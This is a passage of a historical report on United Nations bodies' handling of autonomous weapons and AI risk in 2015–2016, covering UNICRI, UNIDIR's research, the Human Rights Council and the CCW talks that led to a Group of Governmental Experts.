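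The centre has kept to this work. Its best-known products include a toolkit for police forces on the responsible use of AI, written with INTERPOL, and training for investigators of online child sexual abuse. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists eight priority areas, among them deepfakes, facial recognition, cyberattacks, and the malicious use of AI by criminals and terrorists. The list does not include the loss of control over advanced AI. The technology has advanced enough since Beridze invited experts to explain it to delegates that UNICRI now introduces the centre with an AI-generated video of him.

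The centre is also small. A Dutch government register, Rijksoverheid's *UNICRI*, lists four people there: Beridze, an associate programme officer and two fellows. The register may omit some people who work on the centre's projects, but an office of about this size could not do much research on the control problem.

Beridze remained interested in the larger question and later discussed it on a podcast by Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers and officials about AI that could match or exceed people. According to Faggella, in *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*, Beridze contrasted chemical weapons, which were narrow, outdated and eventually unwanted, with advanced AI, which is useful for almost everything and which every country wants. This is a good objection to treating AI as one more CBRN risk, as the 2015 event roughly had.

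### No proposal from governments

No state is on record as proposing a resolution, a mandate or a negotiation on AI safety at the UN in 2015 or 2016. A minor proposal could have escaped notice, but UNICRI and the Future of Life Institute both publicised their UN work on AI and would have had good reason to report one.

The Group of Friends was the most likely sponsor, since its chair had already spoken about AI. After the 2016 event, its members announced that they planned to make a joint statement in the General Assembly's First Committee that October and to prepare a draft resolution for 2017. The statement would cover national action plans for CBRN risks, and UNICRI's account of the draft resolution does not mention AI.

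Other governments raised related concerns only when discussing weapons. In Geneva in April 2015, China reportedly mentioned Hawking's and Russell's warnings about superintelligence. That October, Pakistan asked the First Committee for rules on developing and using AI, as part of its case against autonomous weapons. Neither country went on to propose anything on AI safety, and the mandates for the Geneva talks covered only autonomous weapons.

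Several things probably contributed to the lack of action. For the matter to go further after the side event, a government would have had to take it to a committee itself. Georgia, the obvious candidate, had its CBRN plan to promote. The experts disagreed in public about whether the danger was real, and the two who spoke in New York asked mainly for research.

Private donors were already paying for some of that research. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars for AI safety grants after the Puerto Rico conference. In July 2015, three months before the UN event, the institute announced the first awards, worth up to 7 million dollars in total, to 37 research teams. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation, provided the money. The UN's member states had no part in the funding. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise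 and Perils of AI* describes the General Assembly's "global dialogue" on AI governance, whose first session took place only in 2025.

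## 2015 to 2016: human rights, research and ethics bodies of the United Nations

UN human rights experts, a UN research institute in Geneva and a UN ethics commission in Paris also examined robots or autonomous weapons, as did UNICRI. They could choose their questions more freely than the governments in the CCW, but none of them could make binding rules.

### A ban proposed in a report on protests

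In March 2014 the Human Rights Council asked two of its independent experts for practical advice on how states should handle demonstrations. They were Christof Heyns, whose 2013 report had started the debate on autonomous weapons, and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association. The two consulted police specialists, campaigners and governments, and 54 states attended the last consultation, in October 2015.

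*The proper management of assemblies* (Kiai and Heyns, 2016), dated 4 February 2016, is mostly about matters such as notifying the authorities of a march, filming crowds and using tear gas. Its recommendations on force include the statement that "autonomous weapons systems that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *UN rapporteurs call for ban* that earlier UN reports, in 2013 and 2014, had asked only for a moratorium.

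The intended scope of the recommendation is unclear. The one before it rules out automatic firearms "in the policing of assemblies", but the sentence on autonomous weapons has no such limit, and the campaign read it as a call for a general ban. Heyns may well have wanted that, but a government could object that a report on protests was an unsuitable place to decide which weapons armies may own.

The legal reasoning comes from the rules for police, which are much stricter than those for soldiers. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger. According to Kiai and Heyns, a police officer may use only the least force the situation requires, and the likely harm must be proportionate to the threat. An officer may fire a gun only to prevent death or life-threatening injury, when the danger is imminent and nothing milder, such as an arrest, would work.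 Intentional killing is lawful only if strictly unavoidable to protect another life.

Kiai and Heyns treated necessity, the first of these tests, as a factual question about cause and effect, and called proportionality a "value judgement". They also wanted officers to be individually identifiable and commanders to keep records of their decisions, so that someone would be held accountable for unlawful force. They wrote that when police use advanced technology, officials must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

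These rules make the case against autonomous weapons stronger in policing than in war. A machine might learn to recognise an enemy tank or uniform, but nothing comparable identifies the one person in a crowd who is about to kill someone. Supporters of the technology could answer that a robot has no life to protect and so can wait before firing, as Heyns had accepted for the battlefield in 2013. That would help prevent panicked shooting, but it would not help with the value judgement or with finding someone to hold responsible.

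Heyns repeated the recommendation when he presented the report to the Council on 9 March 2016. Thirty-nine delegations spoke, and the press summary by UN Geneva (2016) does not record any of them mentioning it. The summary gives most speakers only a sentence or two, so it could have left out a passing remark. But it records Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan, which had all called for a ban in the weapons talks, as discussing only protest and their own laws on it.

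China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Russia proposed an amendment to weaken the UN Human Rights Council's endorsement of the report's recommendations. The draft resolution called the recommendations "a useful tool". *Amendment to draft resolution A/HRC/31/L.21* (2016) would have said only that they "might be useful". ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, reported that the Council "resoundingly rejected" the attempts to weaken the text.

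The Council adopted the resolution on 24 March by 31 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions. Cuba, Burundi, China, Russia and Venezuela voted against it. France and the United Kingdom voted for it, and Israel and the United States were among its co-sponsors, although none of these four wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The UN Human Rights Council's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests* (2016) takes note of the report "with appreciation" but does not mention autonomous weapons. It also leaves out the expert group on unmanned systems in policing that Kiai and Heyns had asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene.

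The vote was about protest, so it does not show what states thought of the weapons. Heyns's best legal argument came from policing, but that focus also tied the proposal to a report that several supporters of a ban had other reasons to resist.

Heyns later returned to the subject as a member of the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights. In a record of the committee's drafting, he explains that the word "meaningful" now came before "human intervention" in a paragraph on drones and autonomous weapons in policing. The committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* rules out the use of fully autonomous weapons against people at assemblies, and this prohibition is explicitly limited to assemblies. A general comment interprets the treaty without adding to it, but carries more legal weight than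 a rapporteur's recommendation.

### The dispute over forums

Human rights experts had raised the subject at the UN before the weapons diplomats did. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of the rapporteurs' writings, traces it to a 2010 report to the General Assembly by Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston. In 2014, after the CCW had taken over the talks, Heyns asked the Council to "remain engaged". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic supported him, arguing that the Council's attention would reinforce concern that these weapons could unlawfully threaten people in peacetime as well as in war.

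In September 2016 Heyns put the argument to the General Assembly. He accepted that other UN bodies had an important role, but said none of them played the same part as the Council in domestic law enforcement. If the Council did not deal with autonomous weapons in that area, he wrote, "there will be a clear protection gap".

Supporters of a ban also had a tactical reason to prefer the Council, where no single state could block them. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy (2016)*, an essay by a participant in the Geneva talks who was critical of a ban, treats this as their main motive. At the April 2016 meeting, Egypt, Ireland and Switzerland suggested discussing all autonomous weapons, not only "lethal" ones. The essay calls the attempt to drop the word "highly calculated". Without it, the talks would cover police weapons, which come under human rights law, giving the Council a claim to the subject.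 Several states also asked that month for wording that left room for forums other than the CCW. The essay advises France, which had brought the issue to the CCW, to watch for "leakage".

The suspicion, though reasonable, does not fit everyone the essay names. According to Wareham, Switzerland told the same meeting that a ban would be premature, and explained that it had left out "lethal" because armed forces can also use force against property. The ICRC had long argued that whether a weapon kills depends on the circumstances. If supporters of a ban planned to move the issue to the Council, they missed an obvious chance to begin in March.

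Governments' preferences also changed. Reaching Critical Will reported in 2013 that Brazil had joined France in proposing the CCW as a suitable body. By April 2016, Brazil was among the states that wanted to keep other forums open.

France considered a preventive ban premature, and it thought that in some circumstances autonomous systems "might better respect" humanitarian law than people do. It had reason to prefer the CCW, which works by consensus, because there it could block any text that went further than these views. The essay acknowledges that campaigners accused certain states of using the consensus rule to prolong the discussion.

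There was also a good case for the CCW unrelated to delay. It brought together the states most likely to build the weapons, whereas the Council might have passed a resolution against the votes of China and Russia. Such a resolution might have helped stigmatise the weapons, but it would have left each army free to decide for itself.

Human Rights Watch later wrote that states had approached autonomous weapons mainly through humanitarian law because they were meeting in the CCW. Some states did bring up human rights there. In April 2016 Austria drew attention to the rapporteurs' call for a ban, and Algeria, Ireland and Spain were among the states that mentioned human rights law or the Council's role. The Council still had no formal part in the talks.

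### UNIDIR's papers and briefings

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had been studying what it called "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" since 2013. Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland paid for parts of the work. The institute wanted to give officials "insights and conceptual frameworks" so that they could make their own decisions, and it did not offer policy recommendations. The campaign's briefings, in contrast, ended with a request for a ban.

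The first paper, UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), came out of a three-day meeting in March 2014 that included Heyns, Richard Moyes of Article 36, and specialists in AI, law and military strategy. It argues that autonomy belongs to a particular function of a machine, not to the whole machine. For example, a drone may fly itself while a person chooses its targets. The useful question is therefore "Autonomous in relation to what function?", and the answer matters only together with other variables, such as how predictable the system is and where it operates.

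For more than thirty years, ships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles with little controversy. The guns are defensive, fire at objects, and operate where there are few civilians. The same degree of autonomy would raise very different concerns in a crowded city. UNIDIR advised states to work out which functions and combinations worried them before trying to write a definition, because a technical definition adopted too early would be easy to get around. The advice was practical, but a state that wanted to avoid a decision could also use it to justify more discussion.

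The paper also questioned how much commanders would want these weapons. Many armed forces were centralising their decisions, partly because one badly judged attack can do serious political damage. Giving a machine the authority to attack would go against that trend. Campaigners seldom used this argument, and it may have been more persuasive to a defence ministry than an appeal to human dignity.

On 9 October 2015 UNIDIR held the first side event of that year's First Committee, on the link between autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Diplomats were discussing the two subjects in separate meetings with separate experts. The invitation, UNIDIR's *Cyber and autonomous weapons* (2015), warned that an enemy might hack, reprogramme, jam or take over an autonomous weapon. It asked how anyone would know that such a weapon was "operating as programmed", and whether the spread of autonomous weapons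 would encourage states to develop new cyber weapons against them.

UNODA's *Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) summarises the three talks:

- Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University who had argued against a ban, compared the two kinds of weapon and asked where they overlapped.
- Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, observed that meaningful human control was a major topic in the talks on autonomous weapons but was missing from those on cybersecurity.
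- Heather Roff of Arizona State University spoke about the connections between cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and asked how far existing machines were already artificially intelligent.

Participants then asked how existing forums could adapt to technologies that did not fit their categories. This question was relevant to the CCW, whose mandate covered autonomous weapons but not software attacks that might turn those weapons against their owners.

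UNIDIR took up the cost of autonomous weapons at an event in Geneva on 11 November, the day before the CCW's annual meeting. Its invitation, *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), questions the common belief that autonomous systems save money by replacing people. An army might need fewer mechanics but more software developers, and would have to compete with private companies to hire them. If costs did not fall, one of the main reasons for buying the weapons would be weaker. This argument applied mainly to armies with expensive professional staff, and less to the small groups that Stuart Russell worried about, which would buy finished weapons.

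The programme for April 2016, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016), shows how UNIDIR's approach differed from the campaign's. UNIDIR's lunchtime event was about "Understanding Different Types of Risks". Two days later the campaign held one called "Transparency is Not Enough: Why a Preemptive Ban is Needed Now".

At the UNIDIR event, John Borrie, one of the institute's researchers, spoke about weapons that behave in ways their designers and operators did not intend. In *Unintentional risks*, Borrie (2016) asked whether anyone had systematically mapped these dangers and whether meaningful human control had a safety dimension. The institute addressed these questions at greater length later that year, after a meeting of experts that included Roff, Paul Scharre and Darren Ansell.

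UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) examines how autonomous weapons could kill people by accident, including outside war. Diplomats had concentrated on who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The paper defines an accident as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied disasters in complex and "tightly coupled" systems. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that operators cannot see. Tightly coupled parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. Small errors can then combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening, as at Chernobyl.

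UNIDIR concluded that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Research in aerospace had found that automation can add to an operator's mental workload while leaving the operator less aware of what the system is doing. When something goes wrong, the operator has very little time to work out what the machine is doing and intervene. The conclusion was awkward for governments that relied on human supervision to make the weapons acceptable, and for campaigners who presented human control as the answer.

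Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen in such systems, but it does not predict how often. The paper's examples were reactors, space shuttles and an oil rig, because few weapons of the relevant kind existed. The paper therefore gave states good reason to take accidents seriously, but no estimate of the risk.

UNIDIR also brought AI safety research into the discussion of weapons. It quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other AI researchers had published that summer, on the harm that can result when designers give a learning system the wrong objective. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had presented a similar problem in New York as a danger from future superintelligence, while UNIDIR treated it as a possible fault in a weapon that an army might buy within a few years.

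Diplomats had heard about some of these dangers before, from Noel Sharkey in 2014 and from Ansell and Scharre in 2015. UNIDIR explained them in more detail and did not use them to argue for or against a ban. It also drew on some of the same people as the campaign. Roff and Moyes belonged to the campaign's member groups, so the two sets of briefings were not independent.

Pakistan's delegation almost certainly read the papers. In April 2016 it said that meaningful human control "provides an approach to the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" but did not answer the technological, legal and moral requirements. "The weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" is the title of UNIDIR's project, and a diplomat is unlikely to have come up with the phrase independently. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) had discussed the strengths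 and weaknesses of meaningful human control. But Pakistan already distrusted the idea in May 2014, before that paper appeared, so it was borrowing language for a position it already held, as it did with the researchers' open letter.

### UNESCO, the Secretary-General's scientists and the telecommunications agency

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) is part of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's director-general appoints the commission's eighteen members, who serve in a personal capacity. In 2015 the commission set up a working group of its members on the ethics of robotics. The group produced a preliminary draft report in August 2016, and the commission adopted the final version in September 2017.

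COMEST's subject was much wider than the CCW's. It considered robots in factories, hospitals, homes and schools as well as in war, and asked who is responsible when a machine that can learn causes harm. In its final report, COMEST said that people must keep control over the use of force, which was close to the ICRC's position. The report came after the CCW had decided to create a formal group, so it can have had little effect on that decision.

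The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had a Scientific Advisory Board from 2014 to 2016, and UNESCO ran its secretariat. Its 26 members came from many countries and disciplines. They included the Nobel laureates Ada Yonath and Ahmed Zewail, and Shankar Sastry, a robotics and control engineer who was dean of engineering at Russell's university. Sastry could have explained AI to the Secretary-General, but the board is not known to have given any formal advice on the subject. Its remit was science for sustainable development, and its work on the uses of data probably came closest to AI.

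The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards, became prominent in AI only after this period. It held its first "AI for Good" summit in Geneva in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. The summit was mainly about using AI for development.

| Body | Who set the agenda | Who chose the experts | What it could produce |
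|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | Its 47 member states | The Council appointed the rapporteurs | Reports, panels and non-binding resolutions, by majority vote |
| UNIDIR | Its staff, with project money from governments | Its staff | Papers and briefings |
| COMEST | The commission, within UNESCO's programme | UNESCO's director-general | Reports and advice |
| Scientific Advisory Board | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General, with UNESCO | Advice to UN leaders |
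| AI for Good summit | The telecommunication union and its partners | The organisers | Discussion and partnerships |

Independent experts and institutes could raise a subject more easily than they could get governments to act on it. Heyns and Kiai could recommend a ban without a state asking them to, and UNIDIR could write about accidents while the CCW was still arguing over definitions. But a recommendation reached the weapons talks only if a delegation raised it there, as Austria did with the rapporteurs' call for a ban.

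## 2016: how expert talks became a formal intergovernmental group

The CCW's third informal meeting of experts opened in Geneva on 11 April 2016. Delegates had more to negotiate than in the two previous years, because the members had agreed the previous November that this meeting could recommend further work. Wareham counted 94 countries in attendance: 82 of the treaty's 123 members, one state that had signed without ratifying, and 11 that had done neither. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* gives 95. Both are higher than the figures for 2014 and 2015.

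Michael Biontino of Germany, chairing for the second year running, had invited 34 specialists. The programme published by UNODA (2016) lists six of them in the opening session on technology and the other 28 in sessions on definitions, law, ethics and security. Stuart Russell was not on the list.

Some delegations had discussed the same issues a month earlier. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on a meeting of 20 states and 14 individual experts on 15 and 16 March. Over the next two days, the German foreign ministry co-hosted a workshop in Berlin on how to define autonomy.

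*Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (Walsh, 2016), published on the fourth day of the talks, linked the talks to growing concern about the speed of progress in AI and named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those worried. In Wareham's account of the week, only China mentioned any of these three men.

### The technology session

Monday afternoon's session covered autonomous systems that already existed or that engineers expected soon. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described a survey of military autonomy that his institute was doing that year. Heather Roff gave examples of autonomy in the critical functions of existing weapons. Leon Kester of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, discussed machines that learn and adapt themselves. Markus Höpflinger of the Swiss defence ministry spoke about swarms and teams of people and machines.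 David Shim, a South Korean aerospace engineer, spoke about the international trend towards drones.

Didier Danet of the French military academy at Saint-Cyr defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can move freely, target and fire a lethal weapon, and operate in total autonomy. Probably no existing weapon would meet these criteria, but many would appear in an inventory like Roff's, which covered weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions. SIPRI's survey was still under way, so states argued about definitions the next day without complete information on what existing weapons could do.

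In the discussion afterwards, the Chinese delegate contrasted experts who said that such systems "are designed to be safe" with others, "including Stephen Hawking", who said that AI "may cause the extinction of the human race". The evidence for this remark is firmer than the report of China's opening statement in 2015, because Wareham quotes the delegate's words from notes that campaigners took in the room. The remark seems to have been a debating point against the panel's reassurances. Wareham doesn't record any reply from the experts or any other state repeating the point. Noel Sharkey corrected some myths about AI when he spoke, but Wareham does not say whether extinction was one of them.

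Hawking feared AI that people could no longer control, a risk outside the mandate for the talks. China made no proposal based on his warning. It declined to define autonomous weapons that week, and on Thursday repeated a suggestion from 2015 that states could pre-emptively ban "certain evil weapons".

Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban the weapons before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not exist yet. This was hard to answer for governments that denied having or wanting the weapons, and sixteen states said during the week that none existed. Egypt also saw a contradiction in having national policies on weapons that nobody had. That point is weak, since a ban is itself a policy on something that does not exist yet.

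The British delegation answered on Tuesday that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* develops the same thought from a remark by Brazil. It argues that states could ban earlier weapons without a precise definition because those weapons had existed for decades and everyone knew their effects. Blinding lasers, which Costa Rica had cited on Monday, are at least a partial exception. They had never been used when states banned them, although their effects on people were easy to predict.

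### How a definition could leave existing weapons out

Tuesday's sessions were all about definitions. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer, advised against waiting for a definition, because negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks. Chris Jenks, an American law professor, thought measuring levels of autonomy was unhelpful and told states to concentrate on critical functions. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, went further and said that states should be deciding how broad a prohibition to have, not whether to have one, and should look at how much unpredictable risk a weapon carried.

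Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University proposed a definition covering robotic weapons in which a machine controls the identification and selection of human targets and the start of violent force. Richard Moyes of Article 36 preferred "weapons systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". He said that to keep such control, armed forces need predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the surroundings, timely human judgement and action, and a framework for holding people accountable.

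Ten states gave detailed statements of their own in the morning session, a record for these talks. Three of the definitions show how much the wording mattered. France defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that could move by itself, adapt to an unpredictable environment, and select and attack targets, with no link of any kind to the chain of command. The United Kingdom required a machine that could understand what a commander intended to do "and perhaps more importantly why". Switzerland required only that the weapon could carry out tasks governed by humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human".

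Israel's Harpy, a weapon that homes in on radar, is a useful test of these definitions. The last column below shows what the wording of each definition implies for the Harpy, though the speakers may not have drawn the same conclusions.

| Proposed by | What the definition requires | Would it cover the Harpy? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Movement, adaptation, attack without human help, and no link to the chain of command | Probably not, because the Harpy does not adapt in this sense |
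| United Kingdom | Understanding of a commander's intentions and reasons | No |
| Switzerland | Partial or full replacement of a person in tasks governed by humanitarian law | Probably |
| Suchman | Machine control over selecting and attacking human targets | Probably not, because its targets are radars |
| Moyes | Some autonomy, without meaningful human control | It depends on what the person launching it knows and can still change |

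Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, accused some states of choosing definitions so futuristic that they would never affect any weapon those states might want. Acheson cited the Harpy and the experimental British drone Taranis as evidence that the weapons were not so distant. Acheson edited the daily reports of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign.

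France argued that a loose definition risked confusing future weapons with remotely operated or automatic ones, a reason for strictness that did not involve protecting an arsenal. It also argued that a machine with no link to its commanders would be unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless", and it shared the British belief that such weapons might never exist. But that prediction comes almost entirely from the definition. If a lethal autonomous weapon is by definition one that no sensible commander would want, then Egypt was right that states would lose nothing by banning it, but the ban would not affect any weapon that commanders did want.

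The United States excluded existing weapons in another way. The common definition, which its own policy follows, could cover an air-defence system in automatic mode. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, instead argued that the mandate's phrase "emerging technologies" limited the talks to future weapons and so excluded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. He complained that some speakers treated autonomous weapons as a synonym for self-learning AI, while others used the term so broadly that it included quite simple computerised weapons.

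The ICRC still wanted to discuss existing defensive systems. It did not object to the systems themselves, but it expected future weapons to develop from them, and it asked states to explain how people controlled the ones in service. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, advanced military powers were unlikely to share these details about their missile defences. The essay also acknowledges that the change from existing to future weapons could be hard to see, since a piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ only in their software.

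India offered no definition and called the ones others proposed "self-serving" attempts to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. China and Russia gave none either, though Russia found the Swiss one "interesting". Two lawyers who attended reported in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that the main dispute was over whether to define autonomy at all. Some delegations thought a definition was necessary for a sensible discussion, while many campaigners suspected that seeking an agreed one would only slow the talks. States settled on seeking a provisional working definition.

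### Much discussion of law, little of arms races

Twenty-two states spoke on Wednesday morning about weapons reviews, and several described their procedures in public for the first time. The United States asked the Review Conference to start work on a non-binding document of best practices. India asked how often a review had led a state to reject a weapon. China saw some value in reviews but pointed to the deficiencies of "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms".

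Governments said far less in the sessions on security. Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief, argued that past prohibitions had prevented arms races, and Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center in Moscow warned of a new one. Only China and Pakistan responded on Thursday. Canada, China and India responded on Friday, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) also lists Pakistan for that day. Russell had urged delegates to consider these subjects a year earlier. The sessions came at the end of a long week, when many diplomats were busy with the draft recommendations, so governments may have been more interested than the few responses suggest.

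Outside those sessions, China asked, "How can we face tens of thousands of LAWS on the battlefield?" Dan Saxon of Leiden University College replied that nobody could, because no human or machine interface could cope with such an attack.

### Drafting the recommendations

Biontino circulated his first draft on Tuesday morning, while campaign groups were still making their opening statements. He then held three rounds of consultations, on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday, and states agreed to his fourth version. The consultations were off the record, but the changes to two phrases show what divided the delegations.

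According to Just Security, a majority of states embraced the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe the human role. The Netherlands adopted it as policy that week, announcing that it would not support deploying weapons without such control, though it also rejected a moratorium. The United States thought the phrase subjective and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", because people shape a weapon throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. France objected that a weapon under meaningful human control would not be autonomous as France defined the term.

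Biontino proposed "appropriate human involvement". The American phrase already contained "appropriate", and both earlier phrases contained "human". "Involvement" replaced "control" and "judgment", and *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* explains that the new expression was more neutral because nobody had used it before. It was also weaker. "Control" suggests that a person can change what the weapon does, and "judgment" suggests that a person has weighed up the attack, but "involvement" also covers a programmer who wrote the targeting software years earlier.

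Even then, states did not agree that human involvement was necessary. They recorded a general understanding that "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" were of critical importance and needed further consideration. A government could accept this wording whatever its view. Biontino called the result a "rapprochement" between the two camps, which overstated the agreement, since each camp could keep using its old phrase.

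The other disputed phrase in the first draft called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the subject. Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand asked for "an appropriate forum" instead. The original wording would have let a government oppose a debate in the Human Rights Council or the General Assembly by arguing that every state in Geneva, including those in favour of a ban, had agreed to hold it in the CCW. The change would also protect the option of a separate treaty outside the UN's consensus rules, like the ones on landmines and cluster munitions. Mexico said openly that negotiations on a ban "should not necessarily be done through CCW".

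Only four of the seven were on the campaign's list of states that wanted a ban. The other three, Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, may just have wanted to keep their options open. The agreed text made the subject one of the CCW's priorities "while not prejudging discussions in other fora", which gave the seven what they needed. The European Union (2016) still called the CCW "the relevant forum" in its statement for the Review Conference.

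The main recommendation was that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Arms Debate Set for Next Step* (2016) quotes the group's task as to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The group could therefore recommend options but not write rules, and the CCW's members would decide whether to act on them. The group's list of topics included a working definition, humanitarian law, ethics, the risk of an arms race, proliferation to armed groups and cyber operations. Many delegations supported about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018, but states could not agree on a period and dealt with it in a footnote.

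Much of the last afternoon took place away from the microphones. The log in the United Nations' *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) shows that Biontino opened the session at 16:11, paused it two minutes later for forty minutes, and paused it again just after 17:00 for more than half an hour. When he presented the final text, five states spoke for a total of just over seven minutes. China was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews after Biontino added the words "in the context of LAWS". Cuba called the text a compromise, and Algeria spoke briefly.

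Russia spoke last, describing the recommendations as "informal" and saying that they would not prejudge the Review Conference. It called more formal talks "premature" because states still disagreed about what they were discussing. Just Security reports that a Russian representative also warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion. But Russia did not object, and Biontino brought down his gavel at about ten to six.

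### Doubts in the autumn

From 31 August to 2 September, delegates met in Geneva to prepare for the Review Conference. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) lists 27 states that endorsed the proposed group, including China, Israel and the United Kingdom. India supported further work in vaguer terms.

The United States, which had joined the consensus in April, now said it was too early for a formal group and that more informal talks should come first. Russia was cautious for similar reasons, and noted that the group was only a recommendation. Few states said how long the group should meet or who should lead it. Pakistan, with China's support, asked for the chair to rotate between regions; France and Germany had chaired all three expert meetings.

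In October, 36 states raised autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, four more than the year before. Bangladesh, Hungary and Latvia gave their views for the first time. Most speakers endorsed the group. On 20 October, the United States said it looked forward to continuing the discussions and did not repeat its objection to a formal format. The same day, Russia expressed "major doubts" and said the results of three rounds of informal talks could not be called encouraging.

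In the extracts that Wareham published, no state mentions Russell, Hawking or the open letter. South Africa said AI and robotics bring both challenges and opportunities, and asked states to be mindful of the ethical and legal questions of turning them into weapons. China listed autonomous weapons, outer space and cyberspace as areas that still lacked international rules. Canada stressed the value of hearing from "academics and other experts".

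On 18 October Russell spoke in New York at a side event that the campaign held for First Committee delegates. The other speakers were Wareham, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, who was to preside over the Review Conference. Representatives of at least ten states came, including France, Russia and the United States, three of the governments whose agreement mattered most. The audience was much smaller than in Geneva in 2015, when Russell had addressed the whole meeting.

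Russia took part in one of the campaign's General Assembly briefings for the first time. Its representative read out a written statement, which Wareham's colleagues noted down. He said Russia was grateful for the briefing and open to dialogue but saw no reason to work towards a ban, adding, "We are skeptical, but we listen and discuss at inter-agency meetings." He had brought the text with him, so it cannot have been a response to anything Russell said there. The briefing does not appear to have changed Russia's position, as Russia expressed its doubts to the committee two days later.

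### The Review Conference

Janjua presided over the Fifth Review Conference, which ran from 12 to 16 December. Human Rights Watch (2016) told the opening session that, as far as it knew, no government or campaign group had mentioned autonomous weapons at the previous review conference five years earlier.

A few days beforehand, nine Democrats in the US House of Representatives had written to the secretaries of state and defence to support a pre-emptive ban. They wanted a new CCW protocol to require meaningful human control over each attack. The conference was due to decide only on the form of further talks, although Walsh, in UNSW's *Beware the killer robots* (2017), later described the nine as asking the United States to vote for a ban there.

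The members discussed the proposed group on Tuesday 13 December, in a committee under Ambassador Tudor Ulianovschi of Moldova. Thirty-one states spoke. According to Wareham, every state that raised the subject there or in the general debate supported the group, except Russia. The United States had therefore dropped its objection by then, though it did not explain why in its published statements.

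Support for a ban also grew. Argentina, Panama and Peru declared for one on Monday, and Guatemala and Venezuela on Tuesday, which brought the campaign's list to 19:

| Year | States on the campaign's list, by the date it gives |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Pakistan |
| 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See |
| 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine, Zimbabwe |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua |
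| December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela |

China was not on the list, although Reaching Critical Will had counted it among supporters of a ban in November 2015. In December 2016 China published its first policy paper on the subject, in which it found "uncertainties" about whether international law was adequate for such weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2017).

*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* had dismissed the list in September, when it had 14 names, on the grounds that none of those states could build the weapons alone, then or in the foreseeable future. This is a fair point about power, since a ban without the main military states would bind few of the likely makers. Whether the technical forecast is right depends again on how the weapons are defined. Few countries could build the machine that France described, but if Russell was right that a small weapon needs only cheap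 and familiar components, several of the 14 could probably build one.

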